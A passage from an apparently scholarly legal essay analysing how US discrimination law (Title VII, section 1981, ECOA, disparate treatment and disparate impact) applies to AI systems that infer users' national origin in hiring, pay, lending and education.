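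- On July 6, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring unequal-effect claims under the federal age discrimination law. An appeal at that stage wouldn't bring the case closer to its end, as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

The age claim alone could involve a very large number of people. According to Chang, Workday processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

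### The salary question

If an engineer with a Nigerian name asks a general chatbot what salary to request, and it suggests a lower figure because of the name, Title VII almost certainly doesn't apply. The company behind the chatbot isn't the engineer's prospective employer, and no employer has asked it to decide anything. It isn't an employment agency either, although it could become one if it started matching users with jobs.

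Chang makes the same distinction using *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in Georgia in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question and realized within about 90 minutes that the answer was false. In Chang's view, the journalist was still making the decisions. The engineer also decides what salary to ask for, but is less likely to notice the problem because a figure that is $5,000 too low doesn't look false.

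Section 1981 may apply, because the engineer has a contract with the chatbot company and a Nigerian name may suggest race or an ethnic group such as the Igbo, both of which the law covers. But *Arguello* weighs against the claim, because the engineer did get an answer. If the engineer lives in California, the Unruh Act is a better fit, because it covers national origin and the salary advice is a service.

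Both laws require intentional discrimination, so *Liapes* helps the engineer less than it first seems to. Facebook made users state their age and sex, and it allegedly built tools that used these fields. If an AI company's system stores "probably Nigerian" in a profile and uses it to set the figure, the cases are similar. If the model only learned an association with the name in training, nobody chose to use national origin, and a court might find no intent. The company could also argue that the answer is protected speech.

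The law is much clearer if the employer asks the question. Suppose a recruiter uses the company's own hiring tool to decide what to offer, and the tool suggests less for the engineer with the Nigerian name. Title VII covers pay, so an employer with at least 15 employees is responsible for an offer that is lower because of national origin. If recruiters routinely accept the tool's figures, the vendor may also be liable. The same should be true if the employer puts the tool on its careers page and applicants ask it what to request, because the employer is then using the tool to influence pay.

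If the recruiter instead pastes the résumé into a general chatbot, the employer is still responsible for the offer. The chatbot company looks more like the maker of the spreadsheet, but the comparison is imperfect because a chatbot might lower the figure without being told to.

### The loan offer

The loan offer is the easiest of the six cases to classify. A lender is quoting a rate to an applicant, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies, even if an AI agent rather than a loan officer produced the number. The vendor could be liable too if it regularly helps set the rates. Section 1981 would also apply if the rate depends on ancestry, and the Fair Housing Act would apply if the loan is for repairing the applicant's roof.

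A lender might try to avoid the problem by using citizenship or immigration status instead of national origin. Regulation B allows this to some extent, but section 1981 may not. In *Perez v. Wells Fargo* (2017), a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss a section 1981 claim by immigrants with temporary permission to stay in the US, who said the bank had denied them credit because of their status. A Californian applicant could add a claim under the Unruh Act, which lists both citizenship and immigration status as protected characteristics. If the system charges more only to citizens of certain countries, the lender would probably struggle to present that as a concern about immigration status.

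The credit law doesn't apply when the same person asks a general chatbot what rate to expect, because the company behind the chatbot isn't a creditor. But if the chatbot regularly refers users to lenders, Regulation B's ban on discrimination does cover the company.

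## Disparate treatment under US law

Someone protected by one of these laws still has to prove discrimination. The most direct way is to show disparate treatment, meaning that a company treated them worse because of a protected characteristic and that this caused them some harm.

Disparate treatment law is harder to apply when an AI system guesses where people come from. The guess may be based on a surname and may be wrong. The system may use it without anyone having decided that it should, and the resulting answer may differ from the one other people get without being worse. Most of the leading cases concern Title VII, which covers employment. Courts often interpret other discrimination laws similarly, but not always.

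A company might also object that its system's generalizations are true. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in a case about pensions.

### When the average is true

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid men and women of the same age, seniority and salary the same monthly pension. Because women lived a few years longer on average and so collected more payments, the Department took 14.84% more out of their paychecks than it took from men with the same salary.

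In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the city's Department of Water and Power violated Title VII by requiring women to contribute more than men to its pension plan. It did so even though both sides accepted that women live longer on average and the Department couldn't know how long any particular employee would live. The surcharge was almost a textbook case of accurate statistical discrimination.

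Title VII bans discrimination against "any individual", and Justice Stevens's majority opinion relied on that phrase. The many women who die younger than the average man took home less pay throughout their careers and received no compensating benefit in retirement. Stevens wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying a person it doesn't fit.

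The Department argued that without the surcharge, men would subsidize women. Stevens replied that insurance always involves subsidies. Healthy people help pay for sick people's care, and unmarried workers help pay for married workers' pensions, but hardly anyone considers this unfair.

The Department also said that it had sorted employees by longevity and not by sex. But sex was the only predictor it had used, so its rates divided employees perfectly by sex and poorly by lifespan. The surcharge discriminated against each woman even though women as a group got back what they paid. Stevens added that Title VII has no general defense for an employer whose costs really differ between groups.

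Chief Justice Burger, joined by Justice Rehnquist, dissented on this point. He argued that nobody fully understands why women live longer, and that sorting by sex accounts for all the unknown reasons at once. His argument explains well why proxies are useful, and a lender could make the same argument for nationality. But the majority rejected it in 1978, and it would be weaker for a lender that already has the applicant's income and credit history.

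*Manhart* was about sex, but its reasoning covers national origin too. Stevens wrote that Congress had also outlawed classifications by race and national origin, even though actuaries could certainly find that life expectancy differs by both. For example, a white baby born in the US in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite baby.

The lower courts had ordered the Department to refund the women's extra contributions, but the Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment. It reasoned that pension managers could honestly have believed such plans were lawful, and that sudden repayments might ruin a fund. A company that sold a hiring tool today would have trouble claiming that it, too, had believed its practice was lawful.

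In *Manhart*, the Court left employers an apparent exception by allowing them to give each retiree an equal sum to spend on the open market. Arizona had a similar plan, which from 1974 let state employees defer part of their pay until retirement and then receive it as monthly payments from an outside insurer. Joining was voluntary, but the state chose the insurers, and all of them paid women less per month than men who had saved the same amount. In the resulting case, the Supreme Court found that the insurers' tables sorted people of the same age only by sex, ignoring smoking, drinking, weight and medical history.

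Nathalie Norris, who worked for Arizona's Department of Economic Security, sued and won by five votes to four in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983). The Social Security Administration's *The Norris Decision* notes that employers are not exempt even if every annuity on the market uses separate tables for men and women. By the same logic, an employer who buys a hiring tool can't defend itself by showing that every vendor's model marks down Nigerian names.

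Under Title VII, an employer that pays people less because of their national origin is liable whether it acts on an accurate belief about them, a mistaken belief or dislike.

### Exceptions

Title VII lets an employer hire by religion, sex or national origin, but not race, where this is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the business couldn't reasonably operate without it. The Supreme Court has called the exception extremely narrow. Under *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), a case about the similar exception for age, an employer relying on a generalization must show either that all or nearly all members of the excluded group can't do the job safely and efficiently, or that it is impossible or highly impractical to judge them individually.

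Hardly any generalization about a nationality would pass this test. Even an accurate national average describes many of a country's people poorly. It will also be hard to show that individual judgment is impractical for an AI system, since the system can ask another question.

Credit law also has exceptions. A statistically sound credit scoring system may use an applicant's age, as long as it doesn't count being elderly against them, but no similar exception covers national origin. Regulation B lets lenders consider immigration status because a borrower who has to leave the country may be harder to collect from. Lenders may also follow laws that restrict dealings with citizens of a particular country, such as US sanctions, but under the official commentary they can't refuse applicants simply for coming from a particular country. Our lender's higher rate for applicants who seem to come from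 certain countries is therefore hard to defend, even if those applicants default more often.

### "Because of"

Courts usually decide whether an employer acted because of national origin by asking whether the result would have been the same without it, a standard called but-for causation. The Supreme Court applied this standard in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) to employers who had fired workers for being gay or transgender. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is also attracted to men, the man would have kept his job if only his sex had been different.

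Justice Gorsuch wrote that the test for but-for causation is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", as quoted in the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*. An event can have several but-for causes, so an employer can't avoid liability just by pointing to another one. If a hiring tool lowers an offer because of both a gap in the résumé and a Nigerian name, the name is still a but-for cause as long as the offer would have been higher without it.

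The experiments that change only the name in a prompt apply almost exactly this test. Housing groups have long run a similar one by sending matched Black and White testers to ask about the same apartments. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a company that had lied to her about vacancies. Paired prompts are a natural extension of this kind of evidence, though no court seems to have decided how much they prove about a language model.

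Paired tests of AI systems are easier to run than housing tests, but the tester has to use the same version of the model that made the original decision, with the same system prompt, settings and stored memories. If the vendor has replaced that model, the test may no longer be possible.

When refusals are partly random, it is harder to tell which ones happened because of a person's apparent origin. Suppose a university's chatbot refuses a chemistry question for 5% of students in general and for 30% of students who seem Iranian. Out of 100 students who seem Iranian, it refuses about 30, including about five it would have refused anyway. It refuses the other 25, or 83% of the 30, because of their apparent origin, assuming that seeming Iranian never protects anyone from a refusal. A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so any of the 30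 students could rely on this figure.

Now suppose the rates are 5% and 8%. The chatbot still discriminates, but only three of every eight refusals, or about 38%, are due to apparent origin, so no refused student can show from these figures alone that origin probably made the difference. To show that, the refusal rate would have to more than double, a threshold courts have also used in cases about toxic chemicals.

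Workers can prove causation more easily under Title VII than under Section 1981. Since 1991, Title VII plaintiffs have been able to win by showing that national origin was a "motivating factor," even if other factors also contributed. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway still loses, but doesn't have to pay damages. Under Section 1981, plaintiffs must prove that race was a but-for cause, as the Supreme Court held in *Comcast* (2020).

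Some scholars doubt that one can change a single trait and hold everything else constant. *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, questions both but-for causation as a test for discrimination and *Bostock*'s description of that test as "simple". Issa Kohler-Hausmann, in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), argues that race isn't a separate feature that one can change while leaving the rest of a person's life the same.

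Suppose a test for disparate treatment starts with the résumé of an engineer who has a Nigerian name and a degree from the University of Lagos. If the comparison résumé changes only the name, it describes an Emily Clark who studied in Lagos, which the model may treat as unusual. If it also replaces the degree with one from Ohio State, it changes a qualification that the employer may be allowed to consider. It is probably sensible to run both versions and explain what each one holds constant.

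### Whether anyone intended it

Disparate treatment requires intent but not malice. In *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional sex discrimination because the policy explicitly classified workers by sex.

A written instruction to an AI system is therefore the easiest case. If an employer uses a system prompt to make a model suggest lower pay for applicants from Nigeria, the employer intends to treat them differently. The same is true if the instruction sounds kind, such as "recommend roles that suit the applicant's culture", and the model then excludes Indian applicants from management roles.

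Intent is harder to prove when the company wrote no such instruction but knows what its system does. Suppose a company's tests show that its tool suggests $3,000 less for Nigerian names, and the company sells it anyway. The company could cite *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), which concerned a Massachusetts law that favored veterans for state jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, and legislators knew that the law would hurt women. The Supreme Court found no intent to discriminate because the legislators had passed the law in spite of this effect, not because of it.

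*Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts apply its concept of intent more widely. Even so, *Feeney* would be a weak defense here. Massachusetts sorted people by military service, and some women had served, whereas the tool gives two applicants with identical qualifications different figures because one applicant's name signals where they come from. The vendor knows that the tool treats applicants differently, not just that its results are uneven, and chooses to continue. A court could reasonably call that intentional, although it might want evidence that someone with authority understood the test results.

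Current law probably doesn't treat the pattern as intentional if nobody knew about it. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court said that proof of motive is critical, though courts can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment itself. That inference makes more sense for a manager who repeatedly pays Nigerians less and can't explain why than for a company that bought a model without knowing how it reacted to names. Mobley's claim that Workday intended to discriminate has already failed.

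In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that disparate treatment law can apply to a company that deliberately uses group membership, even for rational reasons, or that hides its bias behind an algorithm. They also argued that the law does little about discrimination that a system learns from its data without anyone intending it.

Others think liability should depend less on states of mind. In *The Content of Our Categories* (1995), Linda Hamilton Krieger described people whose stereotypes distort their judgment without their knowledge, and proposed that workers should only have to prove that their group membership played a role in the decision. A language model with a learned association resembles these people, and her rule would cover it easily. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue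 that the law should hold the people and companies who use AI to objective standards of behavior, so that they can't escape liability just because software has no intentions.

The main objection to recognizing disparate treatment without intent is that Congress has separate rules for unintended discrimination, and the distinction between the two would blur. But those rules cover neutral practices, and a model that reacts to a Nigerian name isn't really neutral, so it fits neither category very well. I think Krieger's proposal handles this problem best, but no court of appeals seems to have adopted it for AI.

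Researchers can now sometimes detect a model's guess about a user in its internal activity. This could help prove causation, because it may show that the model used the user's origin and not, say, the topic of the chat. It wouldn't prove that anyone at the company wanted that, but it could make the company aware of the pattern, which would then be harder to call an accident. If this knowledge creates liability, a company may prefer not to test its system at all.

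### When a cue counts as national origin

An AI system rarely has a field called "national origin", so most cases will depend on proxies for it. According to a summary by the blog Law and the Workplace, the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* (2016) also counts a former country or a region as a place of origin. The guidance was still in effect in late 2025, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*.

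Names are the strongest proxy. In *El-Hakem v. BJY Inc.* (2005), a chief executive insisted on calling Mamdouh El-Hakem "Manny" because he thought clients would prefer a Western name. The Ninth Circuit upheld a jury's finding of discrimination under section 1981 and observed that names often stand in for race and ethnicity. A tool that lowers an offer because of the name Chidi Okafor is still subject to the law even if it never mentions Nigeria.

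Treating people differently because of their accent can also be national origin discrimination. According to an archived EEOC fact sheet, an employer can't base a decision on a foreign accent unless the accent materially interferes with job performance, and can require fluent English only if the job needs it. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), Manuel Fragante, who was born in the Philippines, had the top score on a civil service exam but was turned down for a clerk's job because interviewers found his accent hard to understand. The Ninth Circuit ruled against him because the job involved constant conversation with the public.

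The same reasoning should apply to written English. An employer may use a tool to check whether applicants for a technical writing job write clearly. But if the tool marks down an electrician for an unusual preposition, or treats correct Nigerian English as a mistake, the employer will have trouble linking that to the job.

Courts have been less protective of the choice of language. Ogletree Deakins' *Workplace Language Rules and the EEOC’s Renewed Focus* quotes the EEOC as considering a person's primary language "often an essential national origin characteristic". But in *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980), the Fifth Circuit allowed a Texas lumber store to make a bilingual salesman speak English at work, because he could choose which language to speak. It added that someone who speaks only one language has no such choice. On this view, an applicant who writes to an employer's chatbot in Yoruba because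 she knows no other language has a better claim than one who also speaks English.

Location is the weakest of these proxies. An employer can pay less in Omaha than in Manhattan, and a system that does so isn't treating anyone differently because of national origin. But if the employer picked certain Houston zip codes because many Nigerian families live there, the zip codes would be a stand-in for national origin, and courts treat such a choice as based on national origin itself.

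In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz argue that an AI system that can't use a protected characteristic will tend to find substitutes for it, whether or not anyone wants this. They consider a neutral input a proxy when at least some of its predictive value comes from its correlation with the protected group. By that definition, a zip code is a proxy if it predicts pay only because it reveals who is Nigerian, but not if it predicts commuting time. To distinguish the two uses, a tester could check whether the zip code still affects the pay figure among applicants of the same origin.

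### Wrong guesses

Title VII bans discrimination because of "such individual's" national origin. Read literally, this wording might not protect someone whom an employer mistakes for a member of a protected group. In *Butler v. Potter* (2004), a federal court in Tennessee held that it does not.

In November 2025 materials on national origin, the EEOC (2025) said that the law could cover treating people differently because they "appear to be of a certain ethnic background." FordHarrison's *The EEOC Issues New Guidance Regarding Anti-American Discrimination* (2025) confirms that this applies even when the perception is wrong. The Department of Labor's *National Origin Discrimination* (2019), which covers the department's own employees and job applicants, also prohibits discrimination based on a perceived birthplace, ancestry or accent.

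*EEOC v. WC&M Enterprises* (2007) concerned Mohommed Rafiq, a car salesman from India whose coworkers called him an Arab and a member of the Taliban. The Fifth Circuit held that their abuse could support a claim of national-origin discrimination even though they had his country wrong.

This reasoning would help Ani Sarkissian if an employer's tool misidentified her as Iranian, because many Iranian Armenians have similar surnames, and recommended against her. She has her surname because of her Armenian ancestry, so without that ancestry she wouldn't have had the problem. A Dane misidentified as Nigerian because his VPN routes his traffic through Lagos has a weaker case. His own origin didn't cause the mistake, so he would need a court to accept the EEOC's view.

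The EEOC's view seems better to me, because an employer who rejects someone for seeming Nigerian has acted on national origin whether or not the person is Nigerian. If mistakes about origin were a defense, employers could reduce their legal risk by using less accurate systems.

### How much harm, and what counts as worse

Until recently, most federal appeals courts dismissed discrimination claims about small changes at work. Jatonya Muldrow, a St. Louis police sergeant, brought one such claim. She had worked in plain clothes in the Intelligence Division from 2008 until 2017, when a new commander had her transferred. She said he did it because he wanted a man in the post. She kept her rank and pay, but lost her unmarked take-home car and her regular schedule, and had to supervise neighborhood patrols instead of working with senior officials. The lower courts ruled against her because she hadn't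 shown a "materially significant disadvantage."

In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the requirement that a worker show significant harm, because Congress didn't put the word "significant" in the law. The worker must still show "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of employment. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the city had discriminated.

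A worker still has to show some harm, because discriminating against people means treating them worse. The D.C. Circuit had held that transferring a worker because of a protected characteristic was enough by itself. OnLabor's *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* places the Supreme Court's ruling between that view and the old one. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed only with the result, preferred the D.C. Circuit's approach but expected that nearly every worker transferred for such a reason could meet the new standard.

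An answer that is different but no worse therefore doesn't qualify. If an employer's training assistant explains averages with cricket scores to staff who seem Indian and baseball scores to everyone else, and both groups learn equally well, a harm is hard to find. Some employees may find the assumption insulting, but a single clumsy example is unlikely to change their conditions of employment.

The harder cases involve answers that look equal to the company but not to the employee. Suppose the same assistant advises staff on careers. When asked about a two-year posting abroad, it encourages American employees to go and reminds Indian employees of their duty to their parents. The company could say that both groups got thoughtful advice. But Muldrow's new post also looked equal, with the same rank and pay, yet she had lost things she valued, and that loss counted. An Indian employee could say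 that the assistant had deprived her of an opportunity if she wanted the posting and turned it down on this advice, but not if she wanted to stay home anyway.

The company would also have difficulty with Title VII's separate ban on classifying employees in ways that would tend to deprive them of opportunities. The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026) lists "channeling, steering, or segregating" people into particular jobs among its examples of overt discrimination. The EEOC had human managers in mind, but career advice from a company's own software could also steer employees into particular jobs.

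### The chemistry and salary questions

If the chatbot that refuses the chemistry student belongs to a university that receives federal money, Title VI would apply. Paired prompts could show that the student's apparent Iranian origin caused the refusal. Losing help that classmates got would be enough harm under *Muldrow*, but *Muldrow* interpreted Title VII, not Title VI, so a court might require more substantial harm here.

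The university could say that it was worried about chemical weapons. Even if it had figures showing that students from one country misused information about them more often, *Manhart*'s reasoning would weigh heavily against the university, since nearly all of those students would be harmless.

Export rules give the university a more respectable argument, but still a weak one. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's country. But the rules generally exclude published information and ordinary university teaching, including how common pesticides work. They also depend on citizenship or permanent residence, which the chatbot can't determine from a name. If the question is dangerous, the university can have the chatbot refuse everyone.

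Intent is the weak point in the student's case. An instruction telling the model to be careful with Iranian users would prove it. If the model learned the association in training and the university didn't know, the student would probably lose a claim of intentional discrimination. The student's case would be stronger after a complaint, because the university would then know about the pattern and have to decide what to do.

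Suppose an employer uses a tool to set salary offers, and it suggests $109,600 for the engineer with the Nigerian name and $110,000 for an equally qualified candidate named Emily Clark. The gap is small, about as large as those in the experiments, but lower pay is plainly a harm, and after *Muldrow* the employer can't argue that the harm is too small to matter. The engineer loses nothing if the recruiter ignores the tool and offers both candidates $110,000.

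The employer might reply that the tool only reflects the market and that Nigerian engineers accept less. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument under the Equal Pay Act in *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974). Corning had paid its male night inspectors more than the women who did the same work by day, partly because men wouldn't work for the women's wages. The Court held that the company couldn't take advantage of a market in which women could be paid less. The engineer's national-origin claim falls under Title VII instead, but *Manhart* leads to the same result.

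The engineer's main difficulty is again proof. Individual suggestions can vary by thousands of dollars for other reasons, so finding a $400 gap takes many repetitions, and the employer may not have known about the gap. A lawyer would do better to look for emails in which someone noticed the pattern.

### The EEOC's focus on American workers

The EEOC received 7,856 complaints of national-origin discrimination in fiscal year 2025, or 8.9% of all complaints, according to Ogletree Deakins. The agency's current leadership has particularly emphasized discrimination against Americans. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the agency, promised in February 2025 to protect workers from "anti-American bias", as Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination* recounts. The June 2026 enforcement plan made this one of the chair's four priorities.

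Title VII protects people of every national origin, so it also applies to favorable treatment. If a hiring tool wrongly predicted that Indian workers would be better at math, as employers did in an experiment by Bohren and colleagues, it would discriminate against the Americans it ranked lower.

The EEOC's *Discrimination Against American Workers Is Against the Law* (2025) rejects three common justifications for preferring foreign workers: that customers prefer them, that they cost less, and that employers believe one group is more productive or has a better work ethic. Economists call hiring based on the last kind of belief statistical discrimination, and the agency makes no exception for beliefs that are true.

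The EEOC's reading is more debatable where it treats visa status as national origin. Its guidance lists "H-1B preferred" in a job ad as possible evidence of discrimination. But H-1B visa holders come from many countries, and a preference for them also excludes a naturalized citizen born in India. That looks more like discrimination by citizenship or immigration status, which *Espinoza* distinguished from national origin. The agency has a stronger case if an employer uses the visa to get workers from one particular country. The guidance doesn't bind the courts, and in *Manhart* the Supreme Court criticized a lower court for treating an EEOC guideline as conclusive.

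The agency has also gone to court. In one case, it alleges that cleaning companies rejected American applicants and exploited the Latin American workers they hired (Romero, 2026, *EEOC alleges cleaning firms rejected American applicants, exploited Latin Americans workers*). In another, it sued a recruiting agency that allegedly failed to refer an American applicant and suggested that only non-Americans should apply (Bensen, 2026, *Recruiter for Mountain View company sued over alleged discrimination against American worker*). Neither case appears to be about AI, but a recruiter whose software filtered out Americans would face the same claim.

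In a September 2026 video, Lucas also asked workers whether their employer had "preferred workers of one foreign national origin to serve customers with that same background." The question is relevant to companies that use AI to match staff with customers. A bank can send Spanish-speaking customers to employees who speak Spanish, because speaking Spanish is a skill. If its software instead sends customers with Mexican names to employees with Mexican names, the bank is assigning work by national origin.

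Law360's *What To Know As EEOC Drills Down On Anti-American Bias* reports that some lawyers think the EEOC exaggerates how common anti-American bias is. According to DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*, Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, voted against the revised plan and called it a "dramatic shift" that would harm the workers the agency is supposed to protect. Under the plan, the EEOC will concentrate on intentional discrimination and will no longer sue over neutral practices with unequal results. Workers can therefore expect little help from the agency if they are harmed by an association that a model learned without anyone knowing.

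## Disparate impact and the constitutional objections in US law

An employer can break the law by using software that discriminates, even if nobody intended it to. A neutral practice has a disparate impact if it harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. EU law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. Because plaintiffs don't have to prove intent, disparate impact is the obvious claim for a job applicant harmed by something a model learned in training. The federal government has been trying to narrow this part of discrimination law since 2025, arguing that it pushes employers to discriminate on purpose.

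### The three steps

The Supreme Court established disparate impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power reserved its better jobs for people with a high school diploma or passing scores on general aptitude tests. In North Carolina, where the company operated, 34% of white men had finished high school, but only 12% of Black men had. The lower courts found that the company hadn't intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against it anyway, because the requirements kept Black workers out and had little to do with job performance.

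Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule into Title VII in 1991. A claim now goes through three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Office aims to narrow all three.

Suppose a trucking company screens applicants for dispatcher jobs with software that transcribes recorded interviews and scores the text. The software never receives an applicant's name or birthplace, but it often mistranscribes Vietnamese accents, and 36% of applicants from Vietnam pass, compared with 60% of everyone else.

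First, the rejected applicants have to identify a particular practice and show that it causes the disparity. They could test the cause by having a person transcribe the same recordings and running the scoring again. Their pass rate is 60% of the other applicants' rate, and federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat anything below 80% as evidence of a disparity.

The company then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." The company can test how clearly dispatchers speak, because they talk to drivers all day. But a driver might easily understand someone whom the software can't.

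Even if the company meets that burden, the applicants can win by showing that it refused an alternative that would serve its purpose with a smaller disparity, such as a transcription program trained on more accents.

Even a small error can matter if the employer is selective. Suppose a tool lowers one group's scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the employer interviews only people who score at least 1.5 standard deviations above the other group's average. About 6.7% of the other group would get an interview, but only 4.5% of the group with lowered scores would. The second rate is two-thirds of the first, well under the 80% threshold.

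A tool that works badly in some languages does not automatically have a disparate impact by national origin. In *Garcia v. Spun Steak* (1993), the Ninth Circuit mostly rejected a challenge to a California meat company's English-only rule, because bilingual workers could easily follow it. The court accepted that workers who spoke little English might have a claim. As in *Garcia v. Gloor*, the outcome depends largely on whether the person could have used English.

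Someone who gets worse answers in Yoruba from a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable federal claim, because Title VII doesn't cover the chatbot and section 1981 requires intentional discrimination.

Title VI, which applies to organizations with federal funding, once looked more promising. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court relied on regulations against discriminatory effects when it ruled for Chinese-speaking pupils in San Francisco, whose schools taught them in English without helping them learn it. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's English-only driving test, the Court held that private individuals can't sue to enforce such regulations. That left enforcement to the funding agencies, and in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its Title VI rules on disparate impact. Students therefore can't sue under Title VI if a university's chatbot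 explains chemistry badly in Persian and nobody intended that.

### Does avoiding one kind of discrimination require the other?

The constitutional objection has four premises:

1. An employer is liable if its practices produce an unjustified disparity between groups.
2. To avoid liability, it has to find out which groups its practices disadvantage and change the results.
3. Changing results because of which groups they favor is itself disparate treatment.
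4. Title VII prohibits disparate treatment, and the Constitution doesn't let the government push employers into it.

New Haven, Connecticut, faced this problem after 118 firefighters took its promotion exams in 2003. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of the white candidates passed, compared with 32% of the Black and 20% of the Hispanic candidates. Everyone eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant was white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and a group of firefighters who had done well sued.

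In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that discarding the exam results because of race was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven had no such basis, because the exams were job related and nobody had shown that an equally good alternative existed.

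The Court decided the case under Title VII and left the constitutional question open. Justice Scalia wrote separately that this only postponed a "war between disparate impact and equal protection." He argued that disparate-impact law puts a "racial thumb on the scales" by making employers look at racial outcomes and act on them. But he also suggested that it might survive as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination.

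The second premise is too strong, because an employer that finds a disparity can keep the practice by justifying it. Critics reply that justification is expensive, so many employers will instead adjust their selection numbers to remove the disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items that the 1978 guidelines require for just one type of study showing that a test predicts job performance.

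The third premise is more doubtful. In *Ricci* itself, the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. New Haven instead took promotions away from particular people who had studied for an exam. Pauline Kim, in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), relied on this distinction to argue that employers may check their algorithms for bias and correct it. A company that retrains its transcription software on Vietnamese accents takes nothing from anyone, and the new version applies to every applicant.

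Other corrections are clearly illegal, such as Aigner and Cain's remedy of adding the missing points back when a test underrates a group. Since 1991, Title VII has specifically prohibited this for employment tests, along with separate cutoffs for different groups. Even if adding the points would make the scores more accurate, the employer has to fix the test or find another.

An intermediate case is a company that trains ten equally accurate hiring models and picks the one with the smallest gap between national-origin groups. Each model applies the same rules to every applicant, but the company used group results to choose among them. This should be legal under the remark about test design in *Ricci*. The Office of Legal Counsel disagrees where race is concerned, arguing that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites Justice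 Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. Its view is also hard to reconcile with the statute's third step, where an alternative's smaller disparate impact is what makes an employer liable for refusing it.

### What the federal government has changed

In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. He also told the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge state laws that impose disparate-impact liability.

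The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions, went further on June 9, 2026. In response to a request from the EEOC's chair, it concluded that the agency's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability based on effects alone. The office would keep disparate impact only to detect probable intentional discrimination.

This would change all three steps for the rejected dispatchers. To begin the case, they would need specific facts about the software's effect, which are difficult to get when the vendor keeps its tests secret. The company would only have to show that automatic scoring is "rational, convenient, or helpful," and saving recruiters' time would probably be enough. The applicants would then have to prove that another program works equally well and costs no more, and they would lose if that claim was reasonably debatable.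 More fundamentally, if nobody at the company or its vendor knew about the accent problem, there would be no hidden intent to detect.

The opinion has serious weaknesses as a reading of the statute. In *Griggs*, the employer, Duke Power, lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The opinion's answer is that the risk of intentional discrimination was high because Duke Power had a history of segregation and added a test on the day Title VII took effect. The opinion also cites *Wards Cove* (1989), a Supreme Court decision that had made these cases harder to win, for its strict test of alternatives. But Congress rejected parts of *Wards Cove* in 1991, and the statute requires courts to judge alternatives by the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision.

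It is stronger as a prediction of what the Supreme Court might do. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court limited a similar rule in the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel wants the same limit for Title VII. But in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, though it warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions.

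Executive agencies normally follow the office's opinions, but courts don't have to. The 1991 statute is still law, and workers can still sue employers under it. When the EEOC won't pursue a complaint, the worker can get a letter from the agency permitting a private lawsuit. The opinion expressly leaves out age discrimination, so it doesn't affect the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday*. It also doesn't change state law. California still allows disparate-impact claims in employment, so the June 2026 ruling that let applicants outside California use its law against Workday matters more to them.

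In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed deleting its own disparate-impact rules. The housing change matters less, because *Inclusive Communities* rests on the Fair Housing Act itself. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, so without the regulation a borrower would have to persuade a court that it does.

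The changes would do little for the lender in the loan case, because it uses inferred origin to set the rate, which is disparate treatment. They would help a lender whose model never uses origin but sets higher rates based on factors such as a short credit history, which many recent immigrants have.

### Colorado's two laws

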